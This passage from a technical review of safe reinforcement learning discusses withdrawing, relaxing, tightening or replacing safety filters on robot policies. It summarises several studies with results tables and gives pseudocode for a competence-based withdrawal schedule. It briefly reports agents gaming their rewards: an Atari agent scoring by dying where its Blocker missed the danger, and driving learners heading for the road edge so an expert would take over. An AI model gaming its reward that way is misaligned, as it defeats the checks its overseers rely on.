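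A fixed schedule withdraws the filter whether or not the policy is ready, while a competence-based schedule withdraws it only after the policy passes a test. A second program, usually called a teacher, can also learn a schedule by trying different ones on many agents. The crudest option is to switch the filter off all at once and keep training.

Relaxing the filter is an alternative to switching it off. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes from a model estimated during training. A shield computed from worst-case assumptions about the remaining uncertainty should be able to permit more actions as the estimates improve.

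If $p$ applies to each step, the filter may come back on after the system has left the safe set, when it can no longer guarantee a recovery. Applying $p$ to each episode avoids this, but the policy then has to get through whole episodes without the filter.

### A schedule based on competence

The following schedule switches the filter per episode. It withdraws the filter in stages and restores it completely if the results get worse.

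```
levels = [1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0]   # probability that the filter is on
k = 0                                 # start with the filter always on
needed = 1                            # passes required to move down a level
passes = 0

repeat until training ends:
    train for a block of episodes, switching the filter on
        in each episode with probability levels[k]
    v = share of unfiltered episodes with a violation (0 if none ran)

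    pause learning and run n test episodes with the filter on,
        choosing actions the same way as in training
    i = share of test episodes with any intervention
    s = share of test episodes that complete the task

    if v > v_max or i > i_restore:            # restore the filter
        k = 0; passes = 0; needed = 2 * needed
    else if i <= i_pass and s >= s_min:       # passed the test
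        passes = passes + 1
        if passes >= needed and k < 5:
            k = k + 1; passes = 0
    else:
        passes = 0
```

The test causes no accidents, because the filter stays on. A run of 300 test episodes without an intervention puts an upper bound of about 1 percent on the chance of a violation in an unfiltered episode, provided the filter would intervene before any violation. The bound applies only to the policy as tested, because further training can change the policy. Setting `i_restore` well above `i_pass` keeps chance variation from repeatedly withdrawing and restoring the filter. Each restoration also doubles the number of passes the policy needs before the next withdrawal.

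The robot that always proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall would trigger the filter in every test, so it would never lose the filter. A fixed schedule would eventually remove the filter and let the robot hit the wall. To pass the test, the robot needs a training signal that discourages unsafe proposals, such as an intervention penalty.

The limit on violations, `v_max`, takes effect only after a violation has occurred. On expensive hardware, engineers would set it to zero and restore the filter at the first violation instead of waiting for the end of the block.

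### Fading out a shield in six grid worlds

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compared sudden and gradual withdrawal. Each agent has only partial information about the current state, so a program called a state estimator lists every state the agent might be in. A preemptive shield then permits an action only if the agent can still avoid all forbidden states and reach its goal from any state that might result. Computing the shield took 2 to 167 seconds per environment and required knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

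There were six environments, the largest with about 6,000 states:

- Refuel: a rover crosses a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.
- Obstacle: the agent finds its way out of a maze of traps.
- Evade: the agent reaches a door while escaping a faster robot.
- Avoid: the agent reaches the far corner while keeping its distance from patrolling robots.
- Intercept: the agent catches a robot before it leaves the grid.
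- Rocks: the agent collects a valuable rock and leaves dangerous ones alone.

Carr and colleagues tested withdrawal with DQN and REINFORCE, two of the five algorithms they used to train agents. They counted violations for REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm that learns from complete episodes. Those agents trained for 5,000 episodes, with the shield on for the first 1,000. The team then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, and the agents kept learning in both cases. The table gives violations averaged over the six environments.

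| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, and none occurred while the shield was fully on. The agents therefore violated the specification in 47 percent of the remaining 4,000 training episodes after the sudden switch-off, compared with 0.7 percent under gradual withdrawal. The counts after training also seem to cover 5,000 episodes, which would mean violation rates of 10 percent after sudden withdrawal and 0.1 percent after gradual withdrawal.

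Returns followed the same order. Agents that lost the shield suddenly still earned more than agents that had never had one, and agents that lost it gradually did about as well as agents that kept it.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents remain safe after initial training with a shield. This is nearly true when the shield is withdrawn gradually, but it does not match the results when the shield is withdrawn suddenly.

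### Why did the agents become safer?

Four of the environments explicitly penalize failure. Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle deduct 1,000 points, and Rocks deducts 10 for collecting a dangerous rock. The paper lists no such penalty for Refuel or Evade, but a rover that crashes or runs out of energy ends its episode and misses the 10 points for arriving. The agents never experienced these losses while the shield was always on, just as the robot at the wall never received a collision penalty. Withdrawing the shield added the losses to the training data.

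The agents also had up to 4,000 more episodes to learn from them. The high violation rate after the sudden switch-off suggests that the agents had not learned to act safely while shielded, and that much of their later safety came from this extra training. Freezing the policies after episode 1,000 and running them without the shield would test this directly, but Carr and colleagues do not report such a test.

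The agents kept the state estimator after the shield was removed, so they still had part of the shield's knowledge of the environment. They also trained in small worlds, where an agent repeatedly faces the same few dangers. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two factors from those of the reward and the extra training.

Gradual withdrawal has an advantage possibly because it keeps most episodes successful. Suppose an episode has five moments at which the policy has a 20 percent chance of choosing an unsafe action when the shield is off. Without the shield, the policy fails in 67 percent of episodes. If the shield is active at 95 percent of steps, it fails in about 5 percent. The agent still reaches its goal regularly and can learn from occasional failures, whereas an agent that fails in most episodes may unlearn useful behaviour along with the unsafe actions.

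Agents in the gradual group may also have spent less time without the shield. Carr and colleagues do not say how fast the probability fell, but if it fell in a straight line over the remaining 4,000 episodes, these agents spent about half as much time unshielded as those in the sudden group. That alone would roughly halve violations, but the observed difference is a factor of 69.

### Other comparisons of gradual and abrupt withdrawal

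A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other controlled comparison of gradual and abrupt withdrawal of a safety filter. The closest recent papers study withdrawing or changing something other than a safety filter.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains robots on a simple reward before introducing the full one, either at once or gradually. It hypothesises that a sudden change can shift the estimated values of actions enough to destabilise the policy, but that a very slow one wastes computing time. The same reasoning could apply to a filter, since removing it also changes the value of each proposed action.

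*GIFT* (2026) compares schedules for withdrawing a teacher's guidance from a language model during training. It cautions that the total amount of guidance differs between schedules. The same caution applies to the results of Carr and colleagues.

A fair test would compare gradual withdrawal with an abrupt schedule that has the same number of unfiltered episodes. A linear fade over 4,000 episodes includes about 2,000 unfiltered episodes, so the abrupt schedule would keep the filter on for 2,000 episodes and then off for 2,000. Both groups should start from the same saved policies, and the final tests should run the frozen policies without the filter.

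### A teacher that learns the schedule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) draws on how parents teach a child to cycle, starting with training wheels and moving to lighter protection as the child improves. In its method, CISR, a teacher supervises the learning agent, called the student, using a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student to a safe state when it enters one of them. These interventions differ from a filter that replaces actions, but they also prevent accidents while the student learns.

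The teacher's schedule is a sequence of interventions with two thresholds for each switch. The student moves to the next intervention when its average return is high enough and it breaks the teacher's limits rarely enough. To find a good schedule, the teacher trains a student, measures its final return, and then chooses the next student's schedule using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials.

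The team first tested CISR on Frozen Lake, a 10-by-10 grid in which the student slips sideways on 20 percent of its moves. Two soft resets returned the student to its previous position when it came within one or two squares of danger. A hard reset returned it to the start. The table shows how students performed without supervision after training.

| Supervision during training | Success rate | Training failures |
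|---|---|---|
| Learned schedule | 96% | 0 |
| Soft reset, within two squares | 83% | 0 |
| Soft reset, within one square | 85% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| None | 77% | 3,076 |

The learned schedule started with a soft reset and later switched to the hard one. Turchetta and colleagues explain that students under the hard reset alone explored too little to reach the goal, while those under a soft reset got used to recovering from mistakes that would be final in the real environment.

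The second test was Lunar Lander, in which the student has to land a spacecraft on a pad without sensing its height above the rugged ground. Students trained with the learned schedule landed successfully 89 percent of the time, about the same as students trained without a teacher. They averaged 1.7 failures during training, compared with 1,251 for students without a teacher. But they weren't reliably safe once the teacher was gone. In the results that list failures separately, 10.5 percent of their episodes after the teacher was removed ended in a crash or outside the map, compared with 7.9 percent for students trained without a teacher.

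CISR also has a theoretical condition for safety after the teacher leaves. An unsupervised student can fail in a state where the teacher used to rescue it or in one where the teacher could not have helped. Let $\tau_i$ be the permitted number of visits per episode to the trigger states, $\kappa_i$ the permitted number of failures under supervision, and $\kappa$ the number permitted without it. A student that respects the first two limits also respects the third if

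$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa.$$

If the teacher prevents every failure and engineers will accept failures in 5 percent of unsupervised episodes, the student is ready when it needs at most 0.05 rescues per episode on average. This test is close to the one in the competence-based schedule, and it also depends on the student actually meeting its limits.

CISR changes the type of supervision but never removes it during training, so the student first acts alone at deployment. Learning the schedule also takes many students, 30 for Frozen Lake and about 140 for Lunar Lander. The team measured these students' final returns in the original environment without supervision, and the reported training failures exclude any accidents in those tests. Reusing a schedule can avoid the need to train that many students again. The Lunar Lander schedule also worked for students with noisy sensors, which landed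 83 percent of the time and averaged 2.6 training failures. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses rules of thumb instead of a pre-trained teacher to adjust the agent's safety budget as the agent learns.

### When a human supervisor stops watching

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person supervised agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, the person blocked every action that would cause a designated catastrophe, such as moving the Pong paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and continued the filtering without human supervision for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

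After the handover, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, whereas agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker stopped working after 16 million frames. The agent had learned to score more points by dying in the top right corner, and the Blocker did not detect the danger there. The team corrected errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one per 10,000 frames. A handover can therefore seem successful for a long time and then fail when the agent's behaviour changes.

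Saunders and colleagues also tried ending the blocking completely. The agents then kept learning and received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty was larger than the most reward they could get in an episode. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but continued to cause some.

The team attributed this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a network lose something it had learned. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen collects no new examples of what happens there. Training on other situations can then change its behaviour near the bottom until it causes another catastrophe and has to relearn to stay away.

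To test this explanation, the team counted how often Pong agents tried to cause a catastrophe with the Blocker still on. During ordinary training, they made 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate rose to 0.079 when the policy was made deterministic but kept learning. It fell to 0.003 when only learning was stopped, and to zero when the policy was also made deterministic. Continued training can therefore teach a policy to behave safely without its filter, as it apparently did for Carr and colleagues, but it can also undo that behavior. Engineers who remove a filter permanently should freeze the policy first, or keep a way to restore the filter for as long as the policy is learning.

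Human supervision also becomes less informative as the agent improves. In Pong, the human supervisor needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A more recent method, *UniIntervene++* (2026), has a second learning agent decide when to intervene and keeps the human as a backup.

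### Expert-guided driving

The supervisor can also be another policy. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a learner to drive simulated cars under the supervision of a policy that already drove well. This expert took over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the learner's action. The takeover rule stayed the same, but takeovers became less frequent as the learner chose fewer such actions. An adjustable penalty also pushed the number of takeovers towards a limit of 20 per episode.

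All tests ran without the expert, on roads the learners had not seen. After about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, the learners reached their destination in 85 percent of episodes, close to the expert's 86 percent. They averaged 0.56 collisions per episode, compared with 1.26 for the expert and 8.68 for SAC agents trained alone with a collision penalty. The learners had become largely independent of the expert, but they still averaged about one collision every two episodes, which is far from the standard of a formal shield.

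Without the limit on takeovers, the learners drove straight for the edge of the road, which made the expert take over and earn the reward for them. When these learners drove alone, their success rate was zero.

Peng and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a human supervisor on a single map. After 15,000 training steps, with about six collisions, the car succeeded in 90 percent of unsupervised test episodes. Two safe-learning methods without a supervisor trained for much longer and had hundreds of collisions.

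### Learning about accidents without causing them

Saunders and colleagues argue that an agent without prior knowledge or a model of its environment won't avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Withdrawing a filter allows such trials, and some of them will be accidents. In the study by Carr and colleagues, the gradual group committed 27 violations, which were harmless in a grid world but could have been 27 crashes with real drones. As a policy improves, further examples of failure take longer to collect. If it fails in 0.1 percent of unfiltered episodes, ten more failures will take about 10,000 episodes.

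Even a lot of exposure to safety violations may not teach an agent to avoid them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in a grid world where they could slip into lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

One compromise is to let the policy get into difficulty and intervene before an accident becomes unavoidable. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which presents a method for training self-driving cars with an expert, notes that an early takeover lets the policy see few of the situations its own mistakes create, while a late one may leave no room to recover. When the researchers simulated the expert's plans from states just before a takeover, about 30 percent still risked a collision.

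Intervention penalties and distillation cause no accidents, but they can't show the policy what an unsafe action would actually have led to.

In a simulator, engineers can withdraw the filter as often as they like, and the policy can learn from accidents that harm no one. Turchetta and colleagues suggest learning a teacher's schedule in simulation before using it on physical agents. However, the simulator's accuracy limits what the policy can learn about accidents. Saunders and colleagues note that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

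Engineers can check part of this on the real robot by repeating the competence test with the filter on. If a policy that had stopped triggering the filter in simulation triggers it again on the robot, the simulation differs from reality in a way that affects safety, and the filter is still there to prevent an accident.

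## What happens when the deployed filter differs from the training filter?

Engineers may add a filter to a finished policy, relax or tighten an existing filter, or replace it with a different type or one built on a different model. The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers none of these changes, because it assumes the same filter in training and deployment. The table lists the expected effects and whether anyone has tested them directly.

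| Change | Expected effect on safety | Expected effect on the task | Direct test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a filter | Fewer violations | Often worse, because the filter blocks actions the policy relies on | Yes |
| Relaxing it | Less clearance if the policy relies on the filter, no change if it keeps its own margin | Faster, or no change | None found for a policy trained with the stricter filter |
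| Tightening it | More clearance, if the robot can meet the new limits | Worse if the filter blocks the learned route | Only with further training |
| Replacing it | Depends on whether the new filter works in the states the policy reaches | Often worse until the policy adapts | Partly |

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Adding a filter usually makes a policy safer. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) added a control barrier function filter to policies without changing their training. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, violations fell from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. The H1 also ran longer under aggressive speed commands because the filter prevented violations that would have shut it down.

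Adding a filter can occasionally make a safe episode unsafe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter with an exact simulator to robot policies that act on images and written instructions. Safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. But in one set of 500 paired episodes, the filter made 122 unsafe episodes safe and 7 safe ones unsafe.

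Adding a filter at deployment usually hurts the task performance of a policy trained without one. The policy learned what its actions lead to when nothing filters them, and the filter changes some of those outcomes.

### Chattering

One common result is chattering. The filter blocks an action that would cross a boundary, but the policy's input has hardly changed at the next step, so the policy proposes the same action again. Suppose a policy always commands 1 metre per second towards a wall, and a backup controller reverses at the same speed whenever the next step would cross the limit. Near the limit, the executed command alternates between forward and reverse, so the robot stays safe but shakes without making progress.

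*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid copying a reference motion that reaches forward into a forbidden area. The filter keeps the hand out, which leaves a tracking error, and the error drives the policy to reach forward again. The robot chattered, and its motion was jerky even in cases without violations. A penalty on corrections doesn't fully capture this conflict because the filter's constraints are soft. The filter can loosen them in exchange for a penalty, so a stronger conflict may loosen them further without making the correction bigger.

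Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how fast the commands change. They divide the change between consecutive commands by the time step, then take the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates. A steady command scores zero, while one that flips between +1 and −1 at every 0.1-second step changes at a rate of 20 per second and scores very high.

### The quadrotor experiments

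Their predictive filter planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead for a simulated Crazyflie quadrotor. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight and earned up to 1 point per step, or 250 in total, for staying close to the path. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the extent of the path, so no safe policy could follow it exactly.

The team changed ordinary PPO training in three ways. They filtered the policy's actions, subtracted $\lambda$ times the squared correction from the reward, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. They tried every combination of these changes, training each five times and testing it from 100 starting states.

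Filtering brought training violations close to zero. The penalty raised the return and reduced chattering, and the safe starting states made learning much faster. All three changes together gave the highest return. Policies trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than policies trained the ordinary way. With all three changes, each training step took about five times as long to compute.

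A second experiment compared different penalties. The ordinary policies trained without a filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation, while the others trained with all three changes. The chattering scores come from runs with the filter on.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Chattering | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
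| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $\lambda = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\lambda = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
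| All three changes, $\lambda = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

No policy broke a constraint when tested with the filter on. The few violations during filtered training occurred because the filter's constraints were soft.

Adding the filter lowered the return of every ordinary policy. The unpenalised one lost 22 points, partly because a policy that obeys the constraints can't stay as close to the path. The best filter-trained policy scored 214.1 under the same constraints, so about 14 of the 22 points were avoidable. Most of those 14 points were also avoidable without filtered training, since the ordinary policy with a violation penalty of 0.1 came within 4 points of the best result. Returns within each group had a standard deviation of about 14 points.

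Policies trained with the filter still pushed against it. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, they chattered twice as much as the ordinary policies with a violation penalty of 0.1. Heavier penalties reduced chattering in both groups. The paper doesn't report the number or size of the corrections, so chattering is the closest available measure of how much each policy conflicted with the filter.

At $\lambda = 10$, the average return was the same with and without the filter. Policies like these should also lose little return with a different filter, but the team did not test this.

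The filter in these tests already differed slightly from the training filter. During training, it searched for a safe plan whose first action was close to the policy's proposal. In the tests, it also searched for a second action close to the one the policy was predicted to take. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that this reduced chattering for every training method, but they give no figures for the comparison.

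### From the simulated drone to the real one

The filter changed more when the team flew real Crazyflies. Its linear model of the drone came from simulated flights for training and from real flights for the final tests. The model's largest error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the team designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. The filter's guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors.

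Each policy made five flights, with a maximum return of 375. The unpenalised ordinary policy had a return of 264 and a chattering score of 237. The filter-trained policies had returns between 306 and 316, and their chattering scores fell from 235 to 154 as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 10. But an ordinary policy with a violation penalty of 1 had a return of 312 and the lowest chattering score, 144.

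The filter-trained policies therefore flew well with a filter whose model differed from the one used in training. The team did not also fly them with the training model, so it is unknown how much the new model reduced their performance.

### When adding a filter loses games

A filter mismatch can do much more harm in a competitive task. *Turning Safety into Competence* trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game, in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. It then added a learned filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without one. These are the results for the version with an attacker and a defender.

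| Training without a filter | Win rate, filter off → on | Safe episodes, filter off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed violation penalty | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Adaptive violation penalty | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| CPO | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |

Policies that trained and played with the filter won 77.5 percent of their games. According to the paper, the other policies had not learned to work with the filter and, in some states, repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots tried to score, adding the filter made all four kinds of policy safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. How much adding a filter lowers the win rate therefore depends on the task as well as the policy.

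### Relaxing the filter

Suppose a robot must not cross a line, and its filter keeps the robot's estimated position at least 0.5 metres away. A policy that relies on the filter travels along the edge of the permitted region. If the position estimate is wrong by 0.2 metres, the robot still has 0.3 metres of clearance. Engineers then decide the filter is too cautious and reduce the margin to 0.1 metres. The policy now travels along the new edge, and the same error puts the robot 0.1 metres past the line. A policy that keeps 0.5 metres away by itself still has 0.3 metres of clearance.

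The same difference appears in speed. In the earlier example, a filter capped a robot's speed at its distance from a wall, and the robot started 2 metres away. If engineers double the cap, the policy that always proposes 3 metres per second gets to within 0.28 metres of the wall after one second, instead of 0.74. The policy that proposes a speed equal to its distance is still 0.74 metres away. This second policy is as safe as before, but would need more training to use the higher cap.

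A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a policy with a strict filter and then relaxed the filter, so these predictions rest on reasoning alone. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) explores making a filter more or less conservative during operation, based on an estimate of how trustworthy the policy is on its current input.

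Relaxing a filter can also cause jitter. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) varied $\alpha$, which sets how fast a robot may approach a limit, while a simulated humanoid followed a hand trajectory. In one series of tests, a filter with extra protection against model errors prevented all collisions for values of $\alpha$ up to 30 per second. At 35 and above, its commands jittered severely near the limits and collisions occurred.

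### Tightening the filter

A tighter filter forbids more, which should increase clearance if the robot can meet the new limits. It may not meet them when the change takes effect. If a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and engineers raise the margin to 0.8 metres, $h$ becomes −0.3. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the barrier rule requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h = 0.3,$$

so the robot must back away at 0.3 metres per second or more. If something behind it prevents that, no permitted action exists.

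A tighter filter can also block the route the policy has learned. Suppose a robot reaches its charger through a gap 1.6 metres wide. A margin of 0.5 metres on each side leaves a lane 0.6 metres wide for the robot's centre, but a margin of 0.9 metres closes the gap. Even if there is a longer way round, the policy never needed it in training, so the robot keeps heading for the gap and the filter stops it each time.

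Chen and colleagues warn that a control barrier function filter can create new resting points away from the target, or endless loops, even for a controller that reliably reaches the target without a filter. If a policy drives straight at a wall with the target behind it, the filter removes the forward motion and leaves no sideways motion, so the robot may stay in front of the wall indefinitely.

Jin and colleagues produced a similar failure in a grid world. They trained a policy without a shield, then added obstacles that blocked its best path. With no shield, the agent collided with the new obstacle. A shield that replaced unsafe actions with "stop" kept the agent safe but stuck. With their predictive shield, the agent went round in a loop at the shortest look-ahead, but reached the goal by another route when the shield looked one step further ahead. The longer look-ahead took more computation,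 about 1.15 seconds per step compared with 0.72 for a policy retrained in the new grid.

In a second grid, a gate on the learned route stayed shut until the third time step. The simple shield did best here because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. If the gate had stayed shut longer, waiting would have been a poor choice.

Further training can help a policy adapt to tighter limits. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), robot arms had to hold a component by its handles without tearing or crushing them. A 2-centimetre limit on gripper movement kept forces low in simulation, but the simulated gripper lacked a part of the real one. The team tightened the limit to 1.5 centimetres in one version and 1 centimetre in another, and trained the existing policy for another 200,000 steps with each. They report that this prevented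 damage on the real robots. However, the limit may not have worked as a filter, and they do not report the effect of the tighter limits without the extra training.

### Replacing the filter

Different filters can override the same policy by very different amounts. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested filters on a simulated policy that was safe in only 41 percent of runs without one. Replacing a filter that switches to a fallback with one that makes graded corrections reduced the average size of the overrides by 45 percent. The reduction was 13 percent when the learned safety estimate behind the filters was less smooth. Smaller overrides should disturb the policy less, but they don't by themselves make it safer.

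A new filter can also miss dangers that another would catch. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) took ten unsafe driving policies from early in training and ran them with several filters. The paper's own filter, which checks a backup manoeuvre over several steps, prevented all collisions. Filters that checked only one step ahead still allowed some, mostly at lane boundaries. None of these policies had trained with any of the filters, so the test does not show what happens when a policy loses the filter it trained with.

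An approximate filter works only in some states, and a new policy or environment can take the robot outside them. In *Sim2CBF* (2026), a neural barrier function trained for two obstacles kept the system safe in every test with those obstacles, but in only 11 percent of tests with a single obstacle in the middle. Filters that compute the barrier by simulating a backup policy kept the system safe in at least 94 percent of the single-obstacle tests, because engineers could update the filters' model and constraints.

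The touchdown game shows the same dependence with a fixed filter and different policies. With the filter on, policies trained with it were safe in 87.9 percent of attacker-defender games, while the others were safe in 69 to 77 percent. This is likely because policies that keep pushing against a filter reach more of the states where it makes mistakes.

Moving to hardware can have a similar effect even with the same filter, because the robot may behave differently from its simulation. The move made little difference in *Turning Safety into Competence*, which used its learned filter unchanged on a real robot playing against a person. The robot was safe in 8 of 10 games as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender.

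A policy can recover from a change of filter if it keeps learning. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the reward fell after a shield update during training in three of the five environments, most noticeably after the first update, and recovered as the policy adapted. The new shield used a better model, so even an improved filter can disrupt a policy.

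Updating the shield more often had mixed effects. In one grid world, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the final reward from 5.3 to −10.7 and doubled the share of unsafe episodes to about 10 percent. In another, the same change raised the reward from 57 to 79 but also raised the share of unsafe episodes from 3.6 to 5.4 percent.

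## Should the filter stay in place at deployment?

Engineers who train a policy with a filter have to decide whether to deploy the filter too. Yang and colleagues removed theirs, while Oh and colleagues recommend keeping it. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how well the filter can run on the finished machine and how much harm the policy's remaining mistakes could do.

### The case for removal

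The first objection to keeping a filter is that it takes computing time. A filter has to finish within each control step, often on the robot's onboard computer. The filter that Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to replace took a third of every step with 20 robots. One solution is to use a faster filter. When the safety rule is a single linear limit, for example, a short formula can replace the numerical solver. Learned filters can be fast too. The four-legged robot in *Turning Safety into Competence* ran its policy and its filter on a small onboard computer 50 times a second, which left 20 milliseconds per step for both.

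Engineers can also run a fast check at every step and start a slow search only when the check fails. This lowers the average computation time but not the worst-case time. Because the search runs when the robot is closest to danger, the robot needs a backup action ready in case the search doesn't finish in time.

Noisy state estimates are harder to deal with. In the robot example, the filter caps speed, in metres per second, at the robot's distance from the wall in metres. If the robot is 1 metre away and its estimate is off by up to 0.2 metres in either direction, the cap fluctuates between 0.8 and 1.2. The motion becomes jerky, and the cap is sometimes too high. Subtracting 0.2 metres from every estimate keeps the cap at or below 1, but the robot moves more slowly and still jerks.

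Removing the filter doesn't improve the robot's information, because the policy uses the same sensors. A policy trained with simulated noise might still handle errors better than a filter that treats every estimate as exact. Some filters also need information that the real robot lacks. Yang and colleagues' stair-climbing filter, for instance, needed the distance to the next step, which the real robot couldn't sense. The team would have needed another sensor to keep that filter, even if it had been more permissive or taken less compute. Such missing information seems to be the best argument for removal, though it applies only to some robots.

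Over-caution is a weaker reason to remove the filter. A filter that blocks safe actions lowers performance for as long as it stays on, but the direct remedy is a less restrictive filter. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not lower the best achievable return, although engineers usually have only an approximation. Removing an over-cautious filter may improve performance very little, because a policy that has learned to avoid interventions keeps the filter's wide margins. A policy that still often proposes actions the filter blocks may speed up immediately, but it is also the most likely to crash.

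The last complaint is about needless overrides, which make up a growing share of interventions as the policy improves. Suppose a policy makes an unsafe proposal once in a million steps, and the filter catches every one but also blocks a safe proposal once in 10,000 steps. The filter then intervenes needlessly about 100 times for every accident it prevents, so it is worth keeping if one accident does more harm than 100 needless overrides. This is clearly true for a warehouse robot if the overrides only make it pause for a second and the accident would be hitting a worker. It might not be true for a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, because the braking can itself cause a crash. Training with the filter, or using one that makes small corrections instead of switching to a backup, can make overrides rarer or less disruptive.

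### The case for retention

The formal safety guarantee depends on the filter and does not apply to the policy alone. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof as long as the filter stays in place. If they remove it, they need separate evidence that each new version of the policy is safe.

A low failure rate may also be too high. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained with CBF-RL failed in 7.3 percent of simulated environments when it ran without its filter. Carr and colleagues withdrew the filter gradually, and their agents then committed violations in about 0.1 percent of episodes. Even if a policy failed once in 10,000 trips, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each made 20 trips a day would average two failures a day.

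A limit on the average number of violations doesn't solve this problem. Oh and colleagues argue that engineers should instead be able to state the conditions under which a system never fails in a given way, and that this would also make the system easier to audit.

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a long time. $n$ trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about $3/n$, so showing that a robot fails less than once per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure. That is about 340 years for one robot, or four months for a fleet of 1,000. If engineers retrain the policy, the count starts again. Simulated hours are faster to collect, but they count only as far as the simulator matches reality.

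### What the guarantee assumes

All of this depends on the filter's guarantee holding in practice. The filter's model must match the robot, the sensors must measure the state accurately, and the backup must work when the filter uses it. One fault can break more than one of these conditions. For example, if a drone's motor loses power, the model no longer describes the drone, and the backup manoeuvre may need thrust that the drone can't produce.

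A filter that shares sensors with the policy can also be less useful than its error rate suggests. Suppose a policy proposes something unsafe on 1 trip in 1,000, and the filter misses 1 unsafe proposal in 100. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes, there is one accident in 100,000 trips. But if half of the unsafe proposals happen because glare has blinded the only camera, the filter misses all of those because it uses the same camera. The accident rate is then about 1 in 2,000 trips, which is 50 times as high. Giving the filter a separate sensor would help more here than a better proof.

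Such failures make a filter less useful but do not necessarily justify removing it, because the policy alone would face the same glare and the same weak motor. Removing the filter makes a robot safer only if the filter causes more accidents than it prevents. The paired test in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* gave clear evidence that the filter prevented more accidents than it caused, but that filter had an exact simulator.

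### A recent case for using the same filter throughout

*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) argues for keeping the filter in competitive settings, where an opponent can deliberately exploit a robot's weaknesses. Its main example is the symmetric version of the touchdown game, played by two Unitree Go2 robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. The robots start at opposite ends, and each tries to reach the other's line first. The winner earns 1 point and the loser loses 1. A safety violation still loses the game at once. In a collision, the robot that was closing in faster is at fault, so every violation has exactly one loser.

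The paper measures how vulnerable a policy is by its exploitability. For the first player, this is

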